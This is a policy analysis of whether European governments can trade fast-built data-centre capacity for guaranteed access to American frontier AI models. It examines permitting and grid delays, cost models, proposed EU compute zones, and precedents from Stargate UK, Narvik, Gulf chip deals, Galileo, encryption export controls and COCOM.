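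European law can conflict with American export orders. The EU's blocking statute of 1996 forbids European companies to comply with certain foreign laws, mainly American sanctions on Cuba and Iran. The Commission could try to add an AI export order to the list. The lab's European subsidiary would then have to break either American or European law, but this would not make the parent supply the model. When the United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, most large European companies left Iran despite the statute.

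### The day Washington forbids service

If an order like the one in June arrived after the European site had opened, the lab would switch off its newest models for users outside the United States. The host country would still have the chips on its territory, but no way to log in to them.

| Action | Can the host do it? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power | Yes, within minutes, if the grid contract allows it | The lab loses less than a tenth of its capacity |
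| Stop anyone removing the chips | Probably, with a court order or emergency powers | The host keeps its other options open |
| Take over the site | Yes, but only after weeks | Compute for other models |
| Claim payment | Yes, and quickly if the money is in escrow | Some compensation |
| Obtain the model | No | None |

Cutting the power is quick, but it would punish the company that is probably already asking Washington to lift the order, and it would disconnect any other customers at the site. The threat might also have little force, because an order that bars foreigners from a model might already stop the lab from using it in a building with European staff. A better first step is to suspend permits for the site's next expansion. That would deprive the lab of future capacity without destroying anything, and the host could reverse it as soon as access is restored.

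Taking over the site gives the host useful compute. One gigawatt is about half the compute Europe was likely to have at the end of 2026. The operator could run open-weight models on it, although these are months behind the frontier. If the order covers only one lab, another American lab might be the best replacement tenant. In June, for example, OpenAI's models stayed on sale while Anthropic's two newest models were offline.

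A host that wants step-in rights it can use in a takeover should ask for Nvidia chips in at least part of the site. Most open models already run on Nvidia's chips, while Google's and Amazon's own chips rely much more on their makers' software and support.

A government without step-in rights could still seize the data centre under emergency laws, but it would have to compensate the owners. Several central and eastern European countries also have investment treaties that would let American owners take them to international arbitration. Taking over the data centre under agreed step-in rights is cheaper and far less hostile than seizing it.

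None of these steps gives the host the frontier model. The lab encrypts the stored weights and can withhold the keys from the host while keeping them in the United States. The chips hold a readable copy in their memory while the model runs, but it disappears when the power goes off, and well-designed hardware makes it very hard to extract before then. A host that tried to take the weights would be stealing the lab's most valuable property, and no lab would build there again.

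Hosting therefore can't guarantee service on the day Washington issues an order, though it can provide some money and a large amount of compute a few weeks later. The stronger argument for compute-for-access is that companies with so much at stake would persuade Washington not to issue the order, or to exempt the host.

### Would companies lobby for their hosts?

AI Frontiers argues that if Europe became a major host of leading models, American companies would have more to lose from restrictions. It points out that Nvidia got permission to sell chips to China because China was such an important market.

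The comparison with China is weaker than it looks, because part of the case for selling chips there was that China would otherwise develop its own. When discussing whether Washington would let Europeans buy chips to build a frontier model, Leicht himself notes that this argument doesn't apply to Europe, which wouldn't produce its own chips within five years. Washington could therefore restrict sales to Europe with much less fear of creating a competitor.

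The events of June partly support both sides. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the first weekend to argue against the controls, which shows that a lab will lobby for its own products.

It is much less clear that the lobbying decided the outcome. A week into the cutoff, AI Frontiers predicted that it couldn't last, because shutting out Anthropic's foreign employees would effectively order the company to stop developing new models. Anthropic also made concessions on safeguards and testing. A future order that affected only customers abroad would put less pressure on Washington to settle.

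The first exemptions went to American organisations, which suggests that the government, or perhaps the company, didn't prioritise foreign customers. No host country had an access contract at the time, so what happened in June doesn't show whether a lab would have pushed harder for a host country that had one.

American companies also don't always act together. The report that led to the order came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. OpenAI and Google could gain customers while Anthropic's best models were unavailable, so they had little reason to help. Anthropic was also a poor advocate with this administration. While its staff were arguing their case in Washington, the Pentagon announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models.

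Anthropic doesn't rely on its influence with the government either. In its prospectus, it tells investors that the government could take similar action again, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

Lobbying by labs is therefore more likely to get a host onto a list of exemptions than to prevent an order. For vetted access, Leicht thinks someone involved in the decision needs only a small reason to ask for an ally's exemption, and a data centre provides one. Lobbying works best if the lab has the host's list of users ready before an emergency and at least one company at the site is on good terms with the White House. A host that can attract only one gigawatt of capacity should consider dividing it between two labs, even though each would then have less to lose.

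## Building data centres fast enough to have something to trade

Speed is the main thing a host country can offer, but in much of Europe getting a permit can take longer than the one to two years Leicht allows for opening a gigawatt of data-centre capacity. OpenAI powered up the first 147 megawatts of its Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, in 13 months, according to *The Compute Coalition* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy.

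### Where the time goes

| Stage | Typical time in Europe | What shortens it |
|---|---|---|
| Land | No reliable figures | Sites the state has already chosen and cleared |
| Permits | Two to four years, sometimes more | One application, fixed conditions and a deadline |
| Grid connection | Under 3 years in Italy, 3–5 in Spain, 5–7 in the UK, up to 7 in Germany and up to 10 in the Netherlands | Old power-station sites, or temporary generators |
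| Construction | One to two years | Opening the site in phases |
| Chips | Six months to a year to install them all | Orders placed before the building is ready |

Phillips-Robins and colleagues compiled the connection times from the International Energy Agency and local reporting. The construction range is a rough judgement. For permits and environmental approvals, the Centre for Future Generations' *Special Compute Zones* cites a Commission figure of more than 48 months. The think tank's submission to the Commission also gives a figure of more than 24 months for most member states.

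Some stages can overlap. A developer can join the grid queue while it waits for permits, and the lab can order chips during construction. In most of these countries, the grid connection therefore determines when the site opens, and faster permits alone wouldn't help much.

Data centres are slow to build partly because equipment takes so long to arrive. Large transformers, which change electricity from one voltage to another, now take more than two years to be delivered in North America and can take five. Manufacturers build them to order, so a government that wants a site ready in 2028 may have to help order transformers before it has found a tenant.

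American developers often avoid the queue for a grid connection by generating power on site, usually with gas turbines. This can open a data centre a year or more sooner. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that without it, American timelines would look more like Germany's. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, says it has sold all its turbines through 2028. On-site gas also works better for hundreds of megawatts than for a gigawatt. A European host could use it to open the first phase, but would still need a grid connection for the rest.

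### What a delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of the same 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. For each country, the model compares the total cost of chips, construction, electricity, staff and taxes with 12 years of revenue plus the value of the business at the end. It discounts later income, so a dollar earned in 2030 counts for less than one earned in 2028. The result is the average of two cases, one where the site waits for a grid connection and one where it starts on gas turbines.

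In the United States the data centre is worth about $10 billion. The authors then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | Value lost |
|---|---|
| 18-month delay | $877 million |
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $441 million |
| Six-month delay | $353 million |
| No state tax incentives | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |
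| Hot climate, which needs more cooling | $60 million |

Delay is expensive because the site could be earning nearly $200 million a month. Electricity costs under 5% of revenue in the model's American base case, so it matters less than many governments assume, and wages and land matter even less. Chips and other computing equipment make up 70 to 80% of the upfront cost, and their price is similar everywhere.

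The first six months of delay cost $353 million but the next six add only $190 million, and this uneven rise is a reason for some caution about the exact numbers. The paper also relies mostly on public data and presents its trends as more reliable than any single figure.

The Carnegie model supports the estimate for a gigawatt opened six months early. Ten times the model's six-month loss is about $3.5 billion, somewhat below the estimate's lowest figure of $4.8 billion. The main difference is that the estimate counts the six months of profit as extra, while in the model a delay mostly pushes income into later years.

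European governments don't need to match American electricity prices or tax breaks, because a data centre that opened a year earlier than its American rival could pay twice as much for power and still be more profitable. Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise against spending public money on energy subsidies or tax cuts for such a profitable industry.

Bringing customers to a data centre adds more to its value than most subsidies do. A 5% rise in revenue adds about 8.5% to the value of the site, more than the 3.5% advantage that the model's top-ranked country, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), has over the United States. A host that brings a firm multi-year government order could therefore offset some of the value lost to delays.

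### Which European locations can compete

Countries that build data centres faster generally offer better returns. From approval to first operation, a project takes about 22 months in the UAE, 24 in the United States, 34 in the UK, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Most of the other countries take between two and three years. The UAE and the United States offer the best returns, followed by Finland, Canada and India, with Germany last.

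Finland is the strongest European location in the study, with cheap power and a cool climate. If American projects took a year longer, a Finnish site would be worth more than an American one. A year's delay lowers the American site's value by about 5.5%, so the Finnish site is currently worth at most about 5.5% less.

France is a possible second choice, because the government has already identified sites where large AI data centres can be built quickly. Scotland looks better than the rest of the UK, because grid connections there take roughly three years instead of five or more. Germany is a poor place for a fast deal, and some developers are reportedly going to Belgium instead. Norway isn't in the study, but its hydropower and climate suggest it could do about as well as Finland if it has spare grid capacity.

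These timelines make Europe look faster than it is. They start only once a project has its main permits and has settled where its power will come from. Adding two years for permits would bring a German project to five and a half years. The timelines also end when the first chips start running, but even a 100-megawatt site needs about another year to reach full capacity, and Leicht's benchmark is for a site ten times as large.

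Europe's rivals have problems too. Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE in March 2026 and damaged another in Bahrain. In the model, a long war that delayed construction by a year and raised insurance and shipping costs would push the UAE from first place to sixth, about 8% behind the United States. American states are considering limits on new data centres. A slow but safe European site might still attract a lab that wants to spread its risks, though Europe would get weaker terms in return.

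### Special compute zones

CFG designed its special compute zones to remove the delays that a government can control. The state would choose the sites, assess their environmental impact and publish the conditions a data centre must meet, such as limits on noise and water use. A company would then apply through a single online portal, and the authorities would review all parts of the application at the same time.

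Officials in a zone would have 180 days to decide on a project. If they didn't respond by then, the company could start building, whereas today a project is delayed when officials do nothing.

Spain tried something similar in 2022, when it simplified environmental assessments for renewable-energy projects that met certain criteria. CFG cites an estimate that this halved permitting times. Data centres are more complex than solar farms and need a large, constant supply of power, so a zone might not speed up their permitting as much.

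Each zone would start with at least 200 megawatts of power and grow to between 500 and 1,000. CFG recommends using the sites of old coal plants, which often have grid connections of that size and are already zoned for industry. In Greece, the power company PPC is building data centres in former lignite mines. Reusing a grid connection is probably the most valuable part of the proposal, because it avoids the longest stage in the table.

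The zones would also have three levels of security. Ordinary commercial services would need standard protection, and training large models would need more. The highest level, for uses such as defence, would require special hardware and background checks by intelligence agencies. A government that hopes to hold a copy of a model's weights should build to the top level from the start, because upgrading a finished site would be slow and expensive.

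Obtaining chips is the one stage that no European zone can speed up by itself, because Washington controls their export. CFG suggests that Europe help develop technology that verifies a chip's location, and offer it to the United States in return for equal access to chips across the EU. This would address American fears of smuggling to China. It would also let Washington check on chips in Europe, so the EU should get the promise of supply in writing first.

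### What the Cloud and AI Development Act would change

The proposed Act includes a weaker version of the same idea, called data centre acceleration zones. Each member state would have to designate at least one within six months of the law entering into force, taking grid capacity into account and favouring previously developed land (Euronews, 2026).

Inside a zone, authorities would have 12 months to decide on a permit. A single office would handle applications, and one basic permit would cover the approvals that most data centres need. The Commission could also designate strategic projects outside the zones, which would get a decision within 18 months, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

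The table below shows what these deadlines would mean for a site that matched Abilene's 13 months, assuming power is available when the building is ready.

| Rules | Permit | Building the first phase | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical practice today | 24–48 months | 13 months | 37–61 months |
| Acceleration zone under the Act | 12 months | 13 months | 25 months |
| CFG's special compute zone | 6 months | 13 months | 19 months |

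A zone under the Act would take slightly longer than Leicht's two-year limit, even for a first phase of about 150 megawatts. If a government got the main permits before looking for a tenant, the lab would have to wait only for construction.

The Act would give priority grid connections to projects that meet sustainability criteria, according to Jones Day's *EU Data Center Rules Combine Expansion Incentives with New Energy Obligations* (2026). Separately, the EU's Grids Package encourages countries to prioritise projects that are ready instead of simply following the order of application. Both could help where speculative projects fill the queue, but where the grid itself is full, as in much of the Netherlands, giving a data centre priority makes a factory or housing estate wait longer.

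The Act is still a European Commission proposal, and the European Parliament's research service listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November. If the EU adopts it at the end of 2027, as the Commission hopes, countries would designate their zones by about mid-2028. The first permits could follow in mid-2029, and the first chips could be running in the second half of 2030. The shortage that makes European sites valuable may be over by then.

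Governments that want to trade capacity for access therefore can't wait for the Act. Much of the delay comes from national rules, which they can change. EU law doesn't require an environmental impact assessment for every data centre, but member states often do, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026). A country could assess one former coal plant in 2027 and offer it to several labs at once. The UK has already created AI Growth Zones without an EU law.

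### The gigafactories and the 15% target

The EU's gigafactory programme shows how slow a publicly led project can be. In June 2025, the Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest, and the Abilene site received its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000 chips. The Commission did not open its formal tender, for up to seven sites at a total cost of about €30 billion, until July 2026.

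Each gigafactory was originally planned to have around 100,000 chips. At Abilene's ratio of just over 200 megawatts per 100,000 chips, all seven together would use about 1.4 gigawatts. This capacity would be useful to European researchers and companies, but it is only slightly more than that of the single site in the compute-for-access example.

The Act's larger goal is to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. Jones Day puts the necessary investment at about €200 billion, most of it private. This covers data centres of every kind, including those that store files and run ordinary websites.

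The EU's special envoy for industrial AI went further in late November and proposed raising Europe's share of world computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, 2026). Because the target is a share of the world total, the amount Europe would have to build depends on how fast other regions add capacity.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Epoch AI's forecast that AI data centres will use more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. Based on that forecast, a low estimate of Europe's share would be 15 gigawatts.

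The higher estimate uses the *Europe 2031* forecast, in which Europe's capacity grows tenfold in five years but its share stays at about 5%. World capacity would therefore also grow about tenfold, from about 40 gigawatts at the end of 2026 (Europe's 2 gigawatts divided by 5%). After four years at that rate, the total would be:

40 × 10^(4/5) ≈ 250 gigawatts

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
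| World capacity at the end of 2030 | 100 GW | 250 GW |
| Europe's 15% | 15 GW | 37.5 GW |
| To add in four years | 13 GW | 35.5 GW |
| To add each year | 3.3 GW | 8.9 GW |
| Cost at $35 billion per gigawatt | $455 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| Electricity used in a year | 130 TWh | 330 TWh |

The cost estimate is based on the average price in Anthropic's long-term contracts, and the electricity figure assumes that the sites run all the time. The EU generates roughly 2,700 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year, so the new demand would be about 5% or 12% of that.

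Even the low estimate would require Europe to add more than its current AI capacity every year, starting immediately. It also assumes that world capacity grows only two and a half times in four years, which looks slow given how much the labs have already ordered. Europe is therefore very unlikely to meet the 15% target by 2030.

A country doesn't need 15% of the world's compute to negotiate, though. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think even a single-digit share could give the countries hosting it some influence if they could credibly threaten to take it offline. A gigawatt in 2028 is more useful for a deal with one lab than a plan for 15 gigawatts in 2030.

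### Objections to hosting

**Europe may have too few customers to fill the sites.** European companies use less AI computing than American ones, and a public data centre without tenants would waste a lot of money. In response, CFG cites a McKinsey forecast that European demand for all data centres will grow from about 10 gigawatts in 2024 to 35 in 2030, mostly because of AI. But the forecast could be wrong, and the demand may go to sites elsewhere.

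A data centre built for an American lab doesn't depend on local customers. Most AI services can tolerate the short delay of a connection to another continent, so a site in Finland can answer requests from New York. If the lab signs a lease before construction starts, it also takes on the risk that demand falls short. Doubts about local demand are a much stronger objection to gigafactories that rely on European tenants.

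**Public support would benefit American companies.** The telecoms association Connect Europe (2026) supports the acceleration zones but warns that a few large companies could use their resources to crowd out smaller projects. It wants faster procedures for data centres everywhere, and priority for those that contribute most to Europe's resilience and technological sovereignty.

Supporters usually reply that fast permits cost the taxpayer little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend making the permits conditional on clean energy, grid investment or tax commitments, and a host government can also require model access. This answers the objection about money but leaves the one about space, because a grid connection that goes to an American lab isn't available to a European cloud provider. A government should therefore reserve part of each large site for local companies.

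**Electricity prices could rise.** A gigawatt site uses as much power as a typical nuclear plant produces, and households may have to help pay for the new power lines it needs. The host can require the developer to pay for its own connection and to use less power when the grid is under strain. Developers can afford this, since in the Carnegie model even doubling their electricity costs would reduce the site's value by less than 5%.

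These conditions protect households from network costs better than from higher electricity prices. If demand grows faster than supply, everyone on the same market pays more. The developer would therefore also have to provide new generating capacity by the time the site opened. Gas turbines are the quickest option but add to pollution. The host should write any environmental conditions into its own contract, because the EU may not impose them. A leaked draft would leave new green commitments voluntary, according to Euronews' *EU wants more data centres but won't force new green commitments* (2026).

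**Local residents may block the project.** Opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 American data centres worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to AI Policy Bulletin (2026). Europe has built much less, so a similar backlash may still come. Salvatore d'Ambrosio argues in the same source that the Act should give towns a say, a share of the benefits and commitments they can enforce.

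Consulting residents need not conflict with a 180-day permit if it happens when the government chooses the zone, before any company applies. Residents could then negotiate over noise, water, waste heat and local revenue, and towns could compete to host a zone. This might add six months at the start, but a court case halfway through construction could eliminate the host's whole advantage over Texas.

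## What earlier deals and dependencies delivered

In September 2025 the UK signed a technology agreement with the United States, and OpenAI announced a British data-centre project that same week. By the following April, Washington had suspended the agreement and OpenAI had paused the project. Any European government that tries to trade compute for access would depend on similar promises. It should examine what the parties to each earlier deal promised and delivered, who could change the terms, and whether anyone guaranteed access to models. The same questions apply to older technologies, although the comparison with AI is looser.

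### The UK–US technology deal

The UK–US Tech Prosperity Deal covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum technology. The published text, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*, creates no legal obligations and commits neither side to spending money. Under its AI provisions, the two countries plan to do joint research, have their testing institutes cooperate, and promote exports of chips, data centres and models. The United States did not promise that British users could buy any particular model, or keep using it.

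Under its third section, the deal also takes effect only alongside "substantive progress" on a separate, wider trade agreement, the Economic Prosperity Deal. Either side can leave by giving notice, which takes effect after 180 days by default.

Washington suspended its technology deal with Britain in December 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology policy chief, demanded "substantial progress" in the trade talks, according to Free Malaysia Today's *UK looks to restart cooperation after US suspends tech deal* (2025). American officials objected to British rules on food and industrial goods. ARY News' *US pauses implementation of $40 billion technology deal with Britain* (2025) also lists digital regulation among the objections. The American statement quoted in China Daily's *US suspends implementation of tech deal with Britain* (2025) cited the third section.

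The United States used a condition that British negotiators had accepted three months earlier, so it didn't break the agreement. Leicht's point about volatile government deals is fair, but better wording would have removed at least this excuse. A European government should refuse any clause that makes AI access depend on a general trade negotiation.

According to *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026), talks restarted in February 2026, but the deal had only partly revived by late October. The two sides still disagreed over online safety rules and Britain's 2% tax on the UK revenues of large search engines, social media companies and online marketplaces. The US has threatened 100% tariffs on countries with such taxes. In August the UK said it was willing to reconsider its tax, according to *U.K. Signals Willingness to Reconsider Digital Services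 Tax After Trump Tariff Threat* (Ventura, 2026).

During this dispute, in September 2026, the two defence ministries announced a narrower partnership on AI and autonomous systems, including work to protect critical infrastructure (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)). It concerns military systems that work together, not access to commercial models. But it fits the idea that security agencies can agree on limited matters while trade negotiators are stuck. That is encouraging for a government that wants an exemption for a short list of agencies.

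### Stargate UK and the Loughton site

Stargate is OpenAI's programme for building data centres. In *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025), OpenAI said its models would run on British compute for public services, finance and national security. But it said only that it would "explore" renting up to 8,000 chips from the British data-centre company Nscale in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later.

In April 2026 OpenAI paused Stargate UK, saying it would go ahead when conditions "such as regulation and the cost of energy" allowed long-term investment. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) also notes that the company was cutting its spending plans before a stock-market listing. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* mentions British copyright rules as another concern. In July the Guardian found that OpenAI had apparently never visited one of the main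 sites before announcing the project (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds*).

The British government could enforce little, because its own agreement with OpenAI was voluntary and a company that has promised only to explore a purchase is not obliged to buy.

Microsoft made a firmer commitment to a different Nscale site, at Loughton near London. Nscale promised 50 megawatts there and 23,040 Nvidia chips in early 2027. In October 2026 Microsoft confirmed it had pulled out. BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft pulled out of AI data centre deal with a U.K. startup* (2026) cites British media reports that grid officials had told Nscale the site would have no power until the 2030s. Nscale says it still wants to build at Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

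The two British projects failed for different reasons. A binding contract might have kept OpenAI to its plan or made it pay for withdrawing, but no contract with Microsoft would have connected Loughton to the grid. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had cited Loughton as the country's largest "sovereign" AI data centre. Before a government publicly endorses a site, it should see a grid offer that includes a connection date.

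### Narvik changes tenants

Norway did better, at least at building. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described a hydropowered site at Narvik with 230 megawatts of capacity and a target of 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of 2026. Nscale would build it with the Norwegian industrial group Aker. OpenAI again avoided a firm commitment, saying it welcomed the chance to be an "initial offtaker", or one of the first customers.

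OpenAI never signed a lease at Narvik. Microsoft already had a binding five-year contract there worth about $6.2 billion, according to Modern Power Systems. In April 2026, Microsoft agreed to rent 30,000 more chips at the site, which was originally meant for OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI said it would use Norwegian compute through Microsoft instead, according to ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* (2026). This may be why Fenstad (2026), in *Signerte kontrakt for utvidelse av datasenteret i Narvik*, still called OpenAI a customer in September.

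The building work is going ahead, but late. Fenstad reports that the contractor Hent has signed a contract for three buildings totalling 100 megawatts, due for completion in 2027. EconoTimes' *Nscale’s Active Contract Value Trails Contract Total as Norway Site Slips* (2026) reports that Nscale had only about 25,000 chips running across all its sites at the end of August. To meet the original target, it would have to install several times that number at Narvik alone within four months. Another of its Norwegian sites, at Glomfjord, was six months behind schedule in October.

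The Narvik site kept its value when OpenAI dropped out because it had power and Microsoft wanted the space. That helps a host financially, but an access guarantee signed only with OpenAI would have been worthless after the switch. A host should therefore attach the guarantee to the site, so that anyone who takes over the lease has to provide equivalent model access or bring in a lab that will.

Norway had no such guarantee. Aker and Nscale said only that they would work to give Norwegian start-ups and researchers priority access to compute. This access would help them run open-weight models but would not give them a right to use a frontier model.

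A hosting deal also involves companies the government may never negotiate with. EconoTimes reports that Microsoft and Anthropic account for about 85% of the value of Nscale's contracts. Anthropic can therefore rent compute from a European company without making commitments to any European government. The government has much more influence while the site still needs permits and power than after the companies have signed. Signing doesn't guarantee growth either. *Microsoft dropper enda en Nscale-kontrakt* (Seglsten, 2026) reports that in November Microsoft turned down an option to more than double another Nscale contract.

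### What the Gulf states got for their money

The UAE and Saudi Arabia had to negotiate for chips before they could consider models. In late 2023 the Biden administration effectively barred exports of Nvidia's best chips to both countries because it feared the chips would reach China. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Trump's AI thaw* describes how the second Trump administration relaxed the restrictions in return for assurances that the chips would not go to China. The Emirati company G42 had already sold sensitive China-linked holdings to ease American concerns.

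OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set out plans for a one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts expected in 2026. The UAE would also invest in OpenAI's American data centres, on top of an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. OpenAI developed the agreement in close coordination with the US government.

Washington released the chips in stages. PubAffairs Bruxelles reports that hundreds of thousands of chips a year were permitted, but in November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi state company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting requirements. If they used as much power per chip as OpenAI's Texas data centre, 35,000 chips would need about 70 megawatts, roughly a third of the power for the Emirati project's first phase.

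Neither the UAE's nor Saudi Arabia's arrangement would have exempted its users from the June 2026 order, though both included promises that sound like guaranteed access. OpenAI said the UAE would be the first country to "enable ChatGPT nationwide", but it did not commit to future models, equal timing or how long the service would last. Saudi Arabia signed a memorandum with President Trump that PubAffairs Bruxelles describes as officially granting access to advanced American AI systems, with safeguards, but the deals announced around it were mainly for chips and data centres.

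Leicht told 80,000 Hours that the UAE could hardly have asked for more, because persuading Washington to allow the chip exports was already difficult. European countries start from a better position because they can usually get the chips and few American officials suspect them of passing technology to China. But they have much less money to invest in the United States, and the Gulf's experience suggests that Washington values such investment highly.

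No agreement published since June 2026 appears to contain an enforceable guarantee of frontier-model access. Commercial contracts are often confidential, so a lab may have promised something privately. But without a published clause to copy, the first European government to ask for a guarantee will probably have to draft its own.

### When a data centre becomes a target

According to *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026), the Iranian attacks on Amazon's data centres in the UAE and Bahrain were the first publicly confirmed military strikes on commercial AI infrastructure. In March 2026 Iran also named 18 technology companies as legitimate targets, including Microsoft, Google, Nvidia and Oracle, arguing that they contributed to military action against it.

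Gupta thinks this argument could have some basis in the law of war, which allows attacks on objects that contribute effectively to military action. In May the Pentagon reached agreements with seven companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, to use frontier AI on its classified networks. If one building serves both a hospital and a military targeting system, an enemy has a stronger case for attacking it. Gupta recommends using separate companies and separate buildings for civilian and military work.

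A hosting contract should state whether any armed forces may use the site. Banning all military work would make the site less attractive to some tenants, and the host country's own forces may need to use it. A separate, smaller building for defence work is a reasonable compromise, although an attacker might attack the civilian buildings too.

The comparison with Europe has limits because the Gulf sites were within easy range of a country at war with the United States, while most European hosts belong to NATO. An open attack on one would risk a much larger war, so sabotage is more likely. The locations that look best on cost and power are also in the north, where Finland shares a border of more than 1,300 kilometres with Russia and NATO would need the port of Narvik for reinforcements. Remote sites also depend on a few fibre cables, and ships have repeatedly damaged cables in the Baltic since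 2023.

A host that keeps its reserve compute on the same campus as the American lab could lose both the reserve and the lab's data centre in one attack, so the reserve should be elsewhere. The lab should also have to serve the host from other data centres after an attack, since its models would survive the loss of the building. The strikes also give labs a reason to move some capacity away from the Gulf, which helps European hosts that can build quickly.

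### GPS and the decision to build Galileo

Satellite navigation is the usual example of Europe replacing an American service it couldn't control. The US military runs GPS, and from 1990 it made the civilian signal less accurate, under a policy called Selective Availability, so that enemies couldn't use it to aim weapons. Civilian positions could be wrong by about 100 metres, while American forces had a precise encrypted signal.

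In May 2000, President Clinton ended the Pentagon's policy of adding errors to civilian GPS signals, and civilian accuracy improved overnight to between 10 and 20 metres. American users had suffered too, as they did when Fable 5 went offline, and the US Coast Guard had built a network of radio stations to correct the errors. Pressure from domestic users probably did more to end the policy than European complaints, which is another reason to worry about restrictions that affect only foreigners.

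The European Commission proposed the Galileo satellite navigation system in 1999, and EU transport ministers approved it in March 2002. The United States objected, partly because one planned signal would have overlapped with a new American military signal. The two sides agreed on compatible signals in 2004. Private investors were supposed to pay for much of the system, but that plan collapsed in 2007 and taxpayers took over the cost. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, after Europe had spent roughly €10 billion.

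Galileo doesn't explain why the United States stopped degrading the civilian GPS signal in 2000, because Washington had announced in 1996 that it intended to do so within ten years. Galileo may have influenced the US announcement in 2007 that its next generation of satellites would be unable to degrade the civilian signal. By then, Europe, Russia and China were all building or running alternatives.

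The comparison with AI holds for the basic problem of control, because a foreign government could worsen an essential service on its own and no user had a contract that prevented it. The comparison fails on scarcity, because a satellite can serve another million users at no extra cost, unlike an AI data centre.

The comparison with Galileo also fails because AI changes much faster. Galileo was still useful when it arrived 17 years after the Commission's proposal, because people still needed accurate positioning, but an AI model that arrived even two years late would be far behind. Leicht also estimates that a jointly built frontier model would cost about 50 times what Galileo had cost by 2016.

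Galileo is useful today mainly as a second satellite navigation system alongside GPS. When it failed for about a week in July 2019, most people didn't notice because their phones also used GPS. A European AI model could also be useful as a second system without matching the best American one, provided that users had it installed and tested.

Joint ownership didn't guarantee lasting access for every country that had paid. The UK helped fund Galileo but lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the EU. An alliance that builds shared compute or models should decide at the start what a member keeps if it leaves.

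Commercial satellite services are closer to AI in that a private company can refuse service without a formal order. Gupta cites Planet Labs, an American company that indefinitely withheld images of Iran and the surrounding conflict zone at the White House's request. It would release them only case by case, including for urgent needs. Customers elsewhere lost a product they relied on and had no export rule to challenge.

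### Encryption in the 1990s

For much of the 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon. American companies usually had to limit encryption keys in products sold abroad to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion combinations. The domestic version of the Netscape web browser used 128-bit keys, which nobody could break by trying every combination. In 1995 a French researcher, Damien Doligez, cracked a message encrypted by the export version in eight days with borrowed computers.

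European governments were among the customers for weakened products. Swedish members of parliament and the tax authority used Lotus Notes, an American email and document system. In 1997 Swedish officials discovered that its international version gave the US National Security Agency part of every encryption key. The keys were 64 bits long, but the agency could unlock 24 of the bits and had to guess only the other 40.

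A contract that promises "the same model" should therefore give the European buyer the right to test the service against the version sold in the United States. This comparison is harder with AI because the same model can answer the same question differently, but repeated tests would reveal a large difference between the versions.

The United States loosened its controls on encryption exports gradually. The government allowed stronger encryption for banks in 1997 and relaxed the rules for most customers in January 2000. That October it removed most of the remaining restrictions on exports to the EU and eight other friendly countries, including sales to their governments. The United States has therefore created a broad exemption for allies before, but only after years of lobbying by American companies that were losing sales to foreign competitors.

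That pressure worked because competitors could offer an equally good product. The mathematics of encryption was public, and campaigners exported the source code of the encryption program PGP as a printed book, which volunteers in Europe scanned and turned back into software. Nobody can reproduce a frontier model this way, and the best open-weight alternatives are months behind, so American labs would lose fewer customers to them and Washington would feel less pressure to give way.

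The old export controls on encryption also caused harm long after they ended. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could force many websites and browsers to use the weak export-grade version, because developers had never removed it. If labs build separate foreign versions of their models, they may create similar problems for users in the United States.

### COCOM and the Siberian pipeline

The closest precedent for joint licensing is the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or COCOM. From 1950 to 1994 it kept common lists of technology that its members would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc. By the end its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. It had no treaty, and each government enforced the lists under its own law. Exceptions needed unanimous consent.

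COCOM coordinated its members' export controls for more than four decades without a large institution. But its members had a common enemy, and the United States put pressure on anyone who broke the rules. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg illegally sold the Soviet Union equipment that could make submarine propellers quieter. After the sales became public in 1987, Congress restricted both companies' business in the United States. A coalition that bargains with Washington would have to discipline its members without American help.

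COCOM's members also once defeated an American export control. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried, without COCOM's agreement, to stop foreign companies that used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to western Europe. The British and French governments ordered their companies to deliver anyway, and the Italian and West German governments backed their own companies. The administration penalised several companies but lifted the restrictions in November, after the allies agreed to study their trade with the Soviet Union.

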